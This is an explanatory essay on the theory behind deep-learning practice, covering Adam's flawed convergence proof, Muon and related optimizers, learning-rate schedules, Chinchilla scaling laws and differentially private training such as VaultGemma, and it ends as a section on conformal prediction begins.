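### From AdaGrad to Adam

AdaGrad never forgets a gradient, so its steps keep shrinking, and in deep networks they become too small too soon. Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton dealt with this in 2012 in RMSProp, which they never published as a paper. It replaces AdaGrad's sum with a moving average in which old gradients fade. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined this with momentum, a moving average of the gradient itself. For a single weight with gradient g, the rules are:

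| Method | What it keeps | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nothing | −αg |
| AdaGrad | s ← s + g² | −αg/√s |
| RMSProp | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | −αg/√v |
| Adam | the same v, and m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g | −αm/√v |

Adam also corrects m and v for starting at zero, and adds a tiny constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so v covers roughly the last thousand gradients. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

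Kingma and Ba tested Adam on film reviews, representing each review by its counts of 10,000 words, most of which did not appear in it. AdaGrad beat gradient descent with momentum by a wide margin, as AdaGrad's theory predicts, and Adam did as well as AdaGrad. They also presented a theorem that Adam's regret on convex problems grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of steps. They wrote that the theorem did not apply to non-convex problems such as neural networks, although Adam often did better than other methods there.

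### The proof was wrong

Adam's convergence theorem was false even for convex problems. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, traced the mistake to a step that assumes the effective learning rate, α/√v, never increases. This holds for AdaGrad, where v is a sum of squared gradients and can only grow. Adam replaces the sum with a moving average, a change that made AdaGrad usable for deep networks, but the assumption then fails because v falls once a large gradient has faded from the average.

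Their counterexample has a single weight x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The losses repeat in threes: Cx, then −x, then −x, with C greater than 2. Over each cycle they add up to (C − 2)x, so the best setting is x = −1. Take C = 3, with no momentum and β₂ = 0.1. The gradients are 3, −1 and −1. Gradient descent moves x by −3α + α + α = −α per cycle, which is the right direction. For Adam, v settles into a cycle of its own, at about 8.21 after the steep loss, 1.72 after the next one and 1.07 after the last. The three moves are

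−3/√8.21 = −1.05, +1/√1.72 = +0.76, +1/√1.07 = +0.97

times the learning rate. They add up to +0.68, so x drifts to +1, the worst point available. Adam shrinks the one informative gradient because it is large, and by the time the misleading ones arrive it has mostly forgotten how large gradients can be.

Nobody trains a network with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues proved that a counterexample exists for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which covers the settings people use. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) extended the result to all settings, using the same three-step pattern with a steep slope just above 2. They showed that AdamW and Muon also fail on it, and they note that GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

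The failure is very mild at those values, though. By Heilman and Mohanty's formula for the drift, Adam goes the wrong way in this pattern only if the steep slope is between 2 and about 2.003. In that range the three losses almost cancel, so ending up at the wrong point raises the average loss by less than 0.002 per round.

Reddi and colleagues' remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so the effective learning rate can't rise. In the worked example, v stays at 8.21 and the three moves add up to −0.35, which sends x to −1. AMSGrad needs hardly any extra computation and did at least as well as Adam in their preliminary experiments. An early version of their paper won one of three best-paper awards at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, according to the review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

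Few practitioners seem to have switched to AMSGrad. Heilman and Mohanty say that Adam still appears to be more widely used, and the developers of all three of those language models chose Adam or AdamW after AMSGrad came out. Reddi and colleagues took their example as a reason to prefer a large β₂, but the developers lowered it from 0.999 to 0.95, which cuts the optimizer's memory from about a thousand gradients to about twenty.

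The false theorem in the Adam paper stood for more than three years, and correcting it changed little, though the paper is now one of the most cited in all of science, with nearly 250,000 citations. Engineers had good reason to keep using Adam. The theorem had never covered neural networks, and they could see on their own loss curves that Adam worked. RMSProp had become popular without any theorem. Theorists also found later that Adam does converge if one starts with a particular problem and then picks β₁ and β₂ to suit it, which is closer to what engineers do. Nobody relied on Adam's proof as a guarantee, so this episode doesn't show that errors are harmless in proofs that people do rely on.

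### Shampoo and Muon

Adam treats every weight separately, although the weights of a layer form a matrix. Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer, who had also co-written the AdaGrad paper, took account of this in 2018 with Shampoo. AdaGrad has a fuller version that tracks how the gradients of every pair of weights vary together, but for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs this would take a table of 10¹² numbers. Shampoo makes do with two tables of a million numbers each, one for the rows of the gradient matrix G and one for its columns:

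L ← L + GGᵀ and R ← R + GᵀG, with the step −α L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Like AdaGrad, it came with a regret bound for convex problems.

Muon's step is simpler, but understanding it requires singular values. Any matrix stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions, by amounts called its singular values. For example, the gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Gradient descent would therefore change the layer three times as much along the first direction as along the second. Adam's first step would change all four weights by the same amount, which affects only the direction (1, 1). Muon keeps the directions and sets both singular values to one, giving a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In symbols, it factors the matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular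 values, and uses UVᵀ. In practice, Muon does this to the momentum, not to the latest gradient alone.

Finding the singular values of a big matrix is slow, so Muon pushes them towards 1 with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. The simplest version rescales the matrix so that its singular values lie between 0 and 1, then repeatedly replaces each value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Muon uses five rounds of a faster formula of the same kind. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a quicker way to do the iteration, Newton–Schulz takes 2 to 17 per cent of total training time, depending on the set-up.

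The theoretical case for the step is that it is steepest descent under the spectral norm. A matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input, so limiting an update's spectral norm to η limits how much the update can change the layer's output. The limit applies to each singular direction separately, so the update that lowers the loss most, judging by the gradient, has size η in every singular direction. That update is −ηUVᵀ. In the example, it lowers the loss by η(3 + 1) = 4η. Scaled to the same spectral norm, the gradient descent step lowers it by 3.3η and Adam's first step by 3η.

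Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse published this derivation in September 2024. They also showed that Shampoo, introduced six years earlier, takes exactly this step if its memory is switched off, and they suggested computing the step with Newton–Schulz iteration. According to *Muon Optimizer*, a history on a personal blog, Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon the following month. They had developed it in a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. The derivation preceded Muon's introduction by only weeks, and Bernstein and Newhouse are two of the Muon write-up's seven authors.

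Muon doesn't exactly match the derived method. Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon*, point out that the full derivation multiplies the step by the sum of the singular values, which Muon leaves out. Bernstein later derived how the step should scale with the shape of the matrix. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers Bernstein's rule as an option, but uses Jordan's by default.

### How much does Muon save?

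Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, and NVIDIA lists GLM-5 as another leading open model trained with Muon. Muon has been adopted much more widely than AMSGrad ever was. Moonshot had claimed in 2025 that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, and the inventors of at least seven other optimizers had made similar claims for theirs.

Wen, Hall and colleagues tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) by tuning AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. They trained models with between 100 million and 1.2 billion weights, on one to eight times the usual amount of data for their size. AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as many tokens as any rival to reach the same loss. The best rivals, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices. Their advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models.

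Many of the earlier claims rested on a badly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that people often copied its settings from GPT-3, and that for a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Using the same settings for every optimizer isn't fair either, because the best weight decay for Lion, another optimizer, was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

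*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW on models of up to 4 billion weights, a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.2 times, which agrees fairly well with Wen and colleagues. Muon's extra arithmetic offsets some of this saving. When NVIDIA trained Kimi K2's design on 256 of its chips, Muon did only about 2 per cent less useful work per second than AdamW, so a well-engineered system keeps most of the gain.

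Muon's lead over AdamW may not survive fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller, specialized dataset that developers usually give a language model after pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that once a model has seen enough pretraining data, the AdamW version is better after fine-tuning. Larger models needed less data per weight for AdamW to overtake Muon. If this holds at the scale of the leading models, developers who choose an optimizer by its pretraining loss may pick the one that produces a worse model after fine-tuning.

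### Random numbers work as well

In *Muon is Not That Special* (May 2026), Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues tested whether Muon works for the reason the derivation gives. They built an optimizer called Kaon, which keeps the directions of the update matrix, as Muon does, but replaces the singular values with random noise. To do this with little computation, they changed the coefficients of the Newton–Schulz formula so that the values vary chaotically instead of settling at one. Kaon's step is not the steepest under any norm, yet it closely matched Muon on small GPT-2-style models.

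The singular values still matter somewhat. Deleting the largest 5 per cent of them improved on gradient descent but fell well short of Muon. Shumaylov and colleagues also tried a family of optimizers that runs from gradient descent through Muon to steps that reverse the order of the singular values, so that the weakest directions get the largest changes. The best results came from beyond Muon, in a range that steepest descent can't produce under any norm of this type. Performance seems to depend on keeping a few strong directions from dominating the update, and there are many ways to do that.

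Kaon, a random version of Muon, also provably converges under much the same assumptions that theorists use for Muon. A convergence theorem that covers both can't explain Muon's success.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, reached a compatible result by raising the singular values to powers between 1, which leaves them unchanged, and 0, which sets them all to one, as Muon does. On a model with 124 million weights, the best losses with ordinary momentum were 3.092 for a power of 1, 2.895 for ½, 2.876 for ¼ and 2.887 for 0. So equalizing the singular values helped a great deal, but equalizing them completely was slightly worse than using a power of ¼. Plain Adam scored 2.871, better than any of these, and flattening its singular values didn't improve it much. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found Muon clearly faster than AdamW at this size. One possible reason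 for the disagreement is that Qi and colleagues left out weight decay in their main experiments, and Wen and colleagues consider it essential.

Shumaylov and colleagues suggest that Muon's real advantage is that its step size is easier to choose. In a simplified model, gradient descent beat Muon's type of step when each used its best possible step size at every moment. But the best size for gradient descent varied so wildly that nobody could have set it in advance, while for Muon it was almost constant. They don't claim to have a full theory for real networks, and their largest tests were much smaller than Kimi K2. The exact geometry may matter more at that scale.

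They end by asking whether theories based on this geometry should be expected to give useful practical insights, given that the geometry isn't needed. One such theory already has. Engineers had rescaled weights one at a time for a decade, and the derivation led to an operation on whole matrices that takes little compute. Some engineers now use it on very large models. Sharpness-aware minimization similarly came from a generalization bound. It seems fair to credit a theory for a method it led people to, even if the method works for some other reason, since someone had to think of trying it and most arbitrary changes to an optimizer make it worse.

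But a theory in this position shouldn't be trusted to predict what will work next. Taken literally, the derivation implies that singular values closer to one are better, so some researchers have worked on more exact versions of Newton–Schulz iteration. If random values do just as well, that extra precision is unlikely to improve training. The derivation also didn't predict that AdamW might do better after fine-tuning.

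Some consequences of Muon's step hold regardless of why it is fast. Chen, Li and Liu, in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, showed that Muon with weight decay keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix within a limit. Each step adds at most η to the norm, while a decay of strength λ removes a fraction ηλ of it, so the norm can't grow past 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no weight matrix can increase the length of its input vector more than tenfold. This is a proved property of the trained network, but it is far from a guarantee about the network's behaviour.

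### Learning-rate schedules

Engineers also vary the learning rate during training, whichever optimizer they choose. For years the usual schedule followed half a cosine wave, from a peak down to nearly zero. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a cooldown over, say, the last fifth. The loss drops sharply when the cooldown begins. Engineers found both schedules by experiment.

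*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared real loss curves with a bound that Aaron Defazio and colleagues had proved in 2023 for gradient descent on convex problems. The bound takes the whole schedule as input and gives an upper limit on the loss at the final step. When Schaipp and colleagues plotted it over time, it had nearly the same shape as the loss of a language model with 210 million weights, including the sudden drop. The bound also correctly predicted several things engineers had learned by trial and error, including that the best peak rate for the cosine schedule is about twice that for the newer schedule, and that both best rates fall as one over the square root of the length of training.

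The choice of bound mattered because textbook bounds usually cover the best step so far or an average over all steps, and those look nothing like the real curves. With a constant learning rate, the bound on the final step has an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the cooldown removes that term.

They then used the bound to change two things, starting with how to extend a finished run. An engineer who has tuned the learning rate for 50,000 steps and decides to go on to 100,000 would normally keep the same rate until the new cooldown. The bound implies that the rate should fall to 0.525 of its old value for the added steps, or to 0.375 if the run is made four times as long. Lowering the rate this way reduced the final loss by about 0.01 on models with 124 million and 210 million weights. Getting the same improvement at the old rate would have required training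 6 per cent longer for the doubled run and 7.25 per cent longer for the quadrupled one.

The other change was to replace a 20 per cent cooldown with a steady decline in the learning rate over the whole run, which does better under the bound. This needs a higher peak rate, about twice the old one according to the bound. A sweep of real training runs matched that prediction almost perfectly, so an engineer who trusted the bound could have skipped the sweep. The loss fell from 2.9660 to 2.9535.

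The gains are small and the models are tiny by current standards, but theory set a design value that nobody had found by experiment. It is odd that this worked, because the bound applies to gradient descent on a convex problem, and Schaipp and colleagues used AdamW on neural networks, whose loss isn't convex. They say they can't explain the match. LeCun blamed the demand for convexity for keeping researchers away from neural networks, but here a convex theory describes the training of large networks better than anyone had reason to expect.

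## Are scaling laws a success for theory?

Since about 2020, engineers have mostly used scaling laws to decide how large a model to make and how many tokens to train it on. These laws are formulas, fitted to small training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing power. They work well enough to guide very expensive decisions, but it is less obvious how much theory contributed to them.

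### From learning curves to scaling laws

In 1993 the Bell Labs group that was developing support vector machines faced a small version of the same problem. A new network for recognising digits would take three weeks to train on all 60,000 images, and they wanted to know in advance whether it was worth it. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, proposed training on smaller sets and extrapolating. They assumed that with n training examples

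test error = a + b/n^α and training error = a − b/n^α

where a is the error that both approach as the data grow. This is a power law, because the distance from a falls as a fixed power of n. Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b/n^α. Suppose the test and training errors are 5 and 1 per cent with 10,000 examples, and 4 and 2 per cent with 40,000. The sum is 6 both times, so a is 3 per cent. The difference halves when the data quadruple, so α is ½. With 160,000 examples, the test error should be 3.5 per cent.

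The group used runs on part of the data to predict that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. They then trained it on the full set, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

Theory contributed to this. Physicists had derived power-law learning curves, with exponents between ½ and 1, for simple classifiers with many weights. The exponents measured at Bell Labs were in that range. But Cortes and colleagues also found that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no theory explained.

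That discrepancy looked much larger when Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for modern networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of processor time. Error followed a power law in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, but the exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most theories predicted ½ or 1. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of ½, but about 225 times as much with the 0.128 they measured for translation. A company that used the theoretical exponent to budget for data would have greatly underestimated how much it needed.

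In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did the same for language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and also studied the effects of model size and computing power. With enough data, doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5 per cent. The model's depth and width hardly mattered if the total number of weights stayed the same.

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," Kaplan et al. found all their exponents by fitting curves to data. They also derived some results from these fits. For example, they calculated that the best model size should grow as computing power raised to the power 0.71, close to the 0.73 they measured directly. But they wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of the laws, and they hoped someone would find one, as statistical mechanics had explained thermodynamics.

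### Chinchilla

Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded, unlike Kaplan and colleagues, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computing power. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and judged shorter training by the loss partway through, before the learning rate had come down. That made short runs look worse than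 they would have with their own schedules. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the best model size doesn't follow an exact power law as computing power grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways, one of which uses the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. They derived its shape from learning theory, splitting the loss much as Bottou and Bousquet had. E is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the approximation error of a model with only N weights, and the third is the cost of taking a limited number of training steps on a limited sample. Theory also suggested values for the exponents: about ½ for α, from results on two-layer networks, and at best ½ for β. The fit gave 0.34 and 0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

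For Gopher, N^0.34 is about 7,800, so the second term is 406.4/7,800, or 0.052. The third term works out at 0.251. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computing budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The predicted losses, in nats per token, are

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data, so trading some size for more tokens would improve the model. Chinchilla, which made this trade, beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring 67.6 per cent on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0. The trade may not explain all of the gain, because Chinchilla also used AdamW where Gopher had used Adam, and AdamW gave better results in smaller tests.

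But the constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs and found that the published formula didn't fit them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounted for much of the misfit. Hoffmann's team had also averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. One clue was a margin of error so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

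The refitted formula is

loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which gives about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the predicted gain is only about half as large. The correction also removed a puzzle. At the best allocation, moving computing power between size and data gains nothing, which happens when each term multiplied by its own exponent gives the same number. With the published constants, Chinchilla's two products are 0.028 and 0.046, so it should have had still more data. The old fit in fact recommended about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. With the corrected constants both products are 0.028, and the recommended ratio is about 20.

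The mistake did little harm because the other two methods, which didn't need the three-term formula, had already given the figure of 20. In one of them, the team fixed a computing budget, trained models of several sizes and looked for the one with the lowest loss. So theory gave the formula its shape, but experiments supplied all five constants and would have led to the same decision without the formula. Judged by its effect on practice, Chinchilla is a great success for deep learning science, but learning theory contributed only a small part of that success.

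*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one to two tokens per weight, far below Chinchilla's 20, and later small models far above it. Developers exceed 20 on purpose because that ratio minimises only the computing power used in training, and a smaller model needs less computing power each time someone uses it. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss as Chinchilla with about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30 per cent more computing power, but running it would take half as much. The best ratio also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better data favoured larger models with fewer tokens per weight.

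Researchers are still improving the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's version and Chinchilla's. On one collection of training runs, the combined formula had about a third of the error of Chinchilla's when predicting larger models, but almost the same error as Chinchilla's on the most distant predictions.

### Why a power law?

Theorists mostly began explaining these curves after others had measured them. One common explanation is based on how often different facts come up in text. It assumes that predicting text depends on a long list of facts, that the kth most common fact comes up in proportion to 1/k^1.5, and that a model with room for K facts learns the K most common. Together, the missing facts then come up in proportion to about 1/√K, so quadrupling K roughly halves the avoidable error. A different pattern of frequencies would give a different exponent. *Exact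 Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives an exact version for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, and the results closely match experiments on two real text collections.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted exponents for real language models. Their argument has three steps:

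1. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, but the correlation weakens as n^(−β). (This β is a property of the text, unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.)
2. With P training tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√P. A model can therefore make use of context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. Seeing more context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Putting the usable distance in place of n gives an avoidable loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

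For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should therefore cut the avoidable loss by about 35 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the learning curves of GPT-2-style models within the margins of error, and nobody had adjusted the theory to fit them.

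This is the best evidence so far that theory can predict an exponent, but the prediction wasn't made fully in advance, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ by training language models on the same text. Counting every long context directly is impossible. The theory applies only when data are scarce and the model is large enough, and it assumes that the model quickly learns to use all the context within reach. That context was a few tens of tokens long in their experiments, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

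Other theorists think the data hardly affect the exponent. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) starts from softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. Softmax makes one option nearly certain only when its score is far above the rest, and in toy models the scores grow slowly, as the cube root of the amount of training. The loss then falls with an exponent of ⅓, even when the data contain no power law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalizes this into a hypothesis that a whole class of models shares the same exponents, while the data and the model's design change only the constant factors.

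The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are fairly close to ⅓, which favours the universality hypothesis, but Cagnetta's exponents, 0.185 and 0.141, are well below it. The two accounts may apply to different situations, since the universality hypothesis concerns models that see each token about once, while Cagnetta and colleagues studied models that were short of data.

A third group of results suggests that a model's design can also change the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a model that gains weights during training had a better exponent than an ordinary one, and its advantage widened with scale. Hestness and colleagues had earlier found that better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The difference matters to developers because the fraction of computing power saved by a better exponent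 grows with model size, instead of staying the same as it does when a design only lowers the curve.

Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, accept that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, and they call such prediction a decisive test for any explanation. They also note that Kepler's and Boyle's laws were useful long before anyone could derive them. That is a fair defence of scaling laws as science, but Kepler's laws became a success for theory only when Newton derived them from his theory of gravity.

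### What can a scaling law forecast?

A scaling law predicts the average loss if developers keep doing what they did in the small runs. No theorem bounds how far off the prediction can be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a law a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their curves would eventually contradict each other, with the computing-power curve predicting a lower loss than the data curve allowed. They put the crossing point at about 1.5 times the computing power later used for Gopher, give or take a factor of ten. Their recipe added data too slowly, which Hoffmann and colleagues corrected.

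The forecasts carry over to somewhat different text. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages and found that the loss on books and Wikipedia was higher by a roughly constant amount, so it fell as the loss on web pages fell. Predicting particular abilities from loss is harder. Under the corrected formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.03 nats, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent and Gopher scored 37.

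Some of the difficulty comes from how people score the tests. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because answers are marked all-or-nothing. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and every token has to be right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its score rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent.

Developers can partly get round this by forecasting the probability that a model gives to the correct answers, and then converting it to a score. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* includes a recent test of this approach. Curves fitted to small runs correctly predicted both the probability and the score for a run with eight times as much computing power as the largest small run. But the score was an average over many tasks, and the predicted run used less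 than a seven-hundredth of the computing power used to train Chinchilla.

OpenAI reported a longer extrapolation in 2023. It had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also described a task on which its models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Successes like the programming forecast may not be typical. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data on a range of tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases.

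There is less evidence about harmful behaviour, and it doesn't suggest that loss is a good guide. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla and had an automatic classifier rate their toxicity. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, and they concluded that toxicity was largely independent of loss. However, on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Chinchilla was right 43.6 per cent of the time and Gopher 29.5 per cent. Chinchilla's lower loss came with a large improvement in truthfulness but none in toxicity, so a forecast of loss alone couldn't have predicted both. Neither model had safety training, which developers now use to change such behaviour directly. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found in 2025 that, without such training, larger models weren't consistently better at resisting prompts designed to make them misbehave.

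Extrapolating the harmful behaviour itself may work better. Erik Jones and colleagues did this in 2025 for rare failures, such as helping a user to make a dangerous chemical. They estimated each test query's probability of producing the failure, and found that the highest probability rose predictably as they added queries. From a small test, they could forecast the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many queries. The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, and it works on one finished model, so a developer can't use it to predict how the next, larger model will behave.

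## Which theoretical guarantees do people rely on today?

Differential privacy, conformal prediction and randomized smoothing come with proofs that apply to neural networks of any size, and people already rely on the first two. There is no proof that scaling laws or forecasts of rare failures will hold.

### Differential privacy

Language models can memorize passages from their training data, including personal details, and repeat them to strangers. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

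P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without your record, so *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) compares this to letting each person opt out. The second number, δ, is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit set by ε.

If ε is 2 and δ is treated as zero, studying the model can multiply an attacker's odds that your letter was in the training data by at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure can become at most about 88 per cent sure, and one who starts out 0.1 per cent sure can reach at most about 0.7 per cent. These limits hold however much computing power the attacker has.

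The best-known use of differential privacy is the 2020 US Census, which doesn't involve a neural network. The Census Bureau had found that it could reconstruct individual records from the tables it published for 2010, and match about 52 million of them to named people. For 2020, it added random noise to the counts for areas smaller than a state. States used those counts to draw electoral districts. The noise can make counts for the smallest areas quite inaccurate, and Alabama sued over this, unsuccessfully, in 2021. The Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, which lets an attacker's odds of being right about someone rise by a factor of about 330 million. The theorem alone therefore guarantees very little privacy, though the noise probably provides much more.

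For neural networks, the standard method comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), by Martín Abadi and colleagues. It changes stochastic gradient descent in two ways:

1. Shorten ("clip") each example's gradient so that its length is at most a fixed limit, C.
2. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to C.

One example can then shift the total by at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Each step still leaks a little information, so a calculation called a privacy accountant tracks the total leakage over the whole run. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Abadi and colleagues' more careful accounting strengthened the guarantee without changing the algorithm, making it possible to prove values of ε below 10.

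Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used this method at Google to train a language model with a billion weights from scratch. Their guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training required batches of about 518,000 sequences. At each step, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61C to the total for each weight. After dividing by the batch size, the noise across all billion weights has a length of about 0.04C. With the same noise and a batch of 500, its length would be about 39C, far longer than the signal, which can't exceed C.

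Over 100,000 steps, that comes to about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or more than 50,000 per weight, compared with Chinchilla's 20. By the usual estimate, VaultGemma took about half as much computing power as Chinchilla, a model 70 times its size. Its scores, in per cent, were still far below those of Google's ordinary model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
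|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. But VaultGemma doesn't seem to memorize its training text. When they gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

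The guarantee covers a sequence, though, not a person or a fact. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies, the general rule gives an ε of 14, which allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of up to 1.2 million. So a secret that appears on many web pages has little proven protection.

Private training can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that were newer than its original training data. They asked it to write articles on those products and checked each claim automatically. When it was fine-tuned without privacy, the real articles supported 37.7 per cent of its claims. That fell to 33.8 per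 cent with ε at 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε at 8, the stricter setting. The model scored 32.9 per cent before any fine-tuning, so with ε at 8 it had learned nothing measurable about the new products.

These private models made up false facts instead of leaving out rare ones. Ramesh and colleagues think this happens because the noise spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones. VaultGemma was also less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models. A hospital that wants to train a model on patient records needs both privacy and accuracy, but it would have to trade one for the other. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that private training can also amplify existing biases and is very sensitive to its hyperparameters.

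Google released VaultGemma mainly for research, but it has also used private training for the models that suggest words on its phone keyboard. Suggesting words is a much easier task, since a wrong suggestion does the user little harm.

### Conformal prediction

A classifier that reports 95 per cent confidence may be right far less often than that. Conformal prediction replaces its single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over decades, and Vapnik co-authored one of the earliest papers, in 1998.

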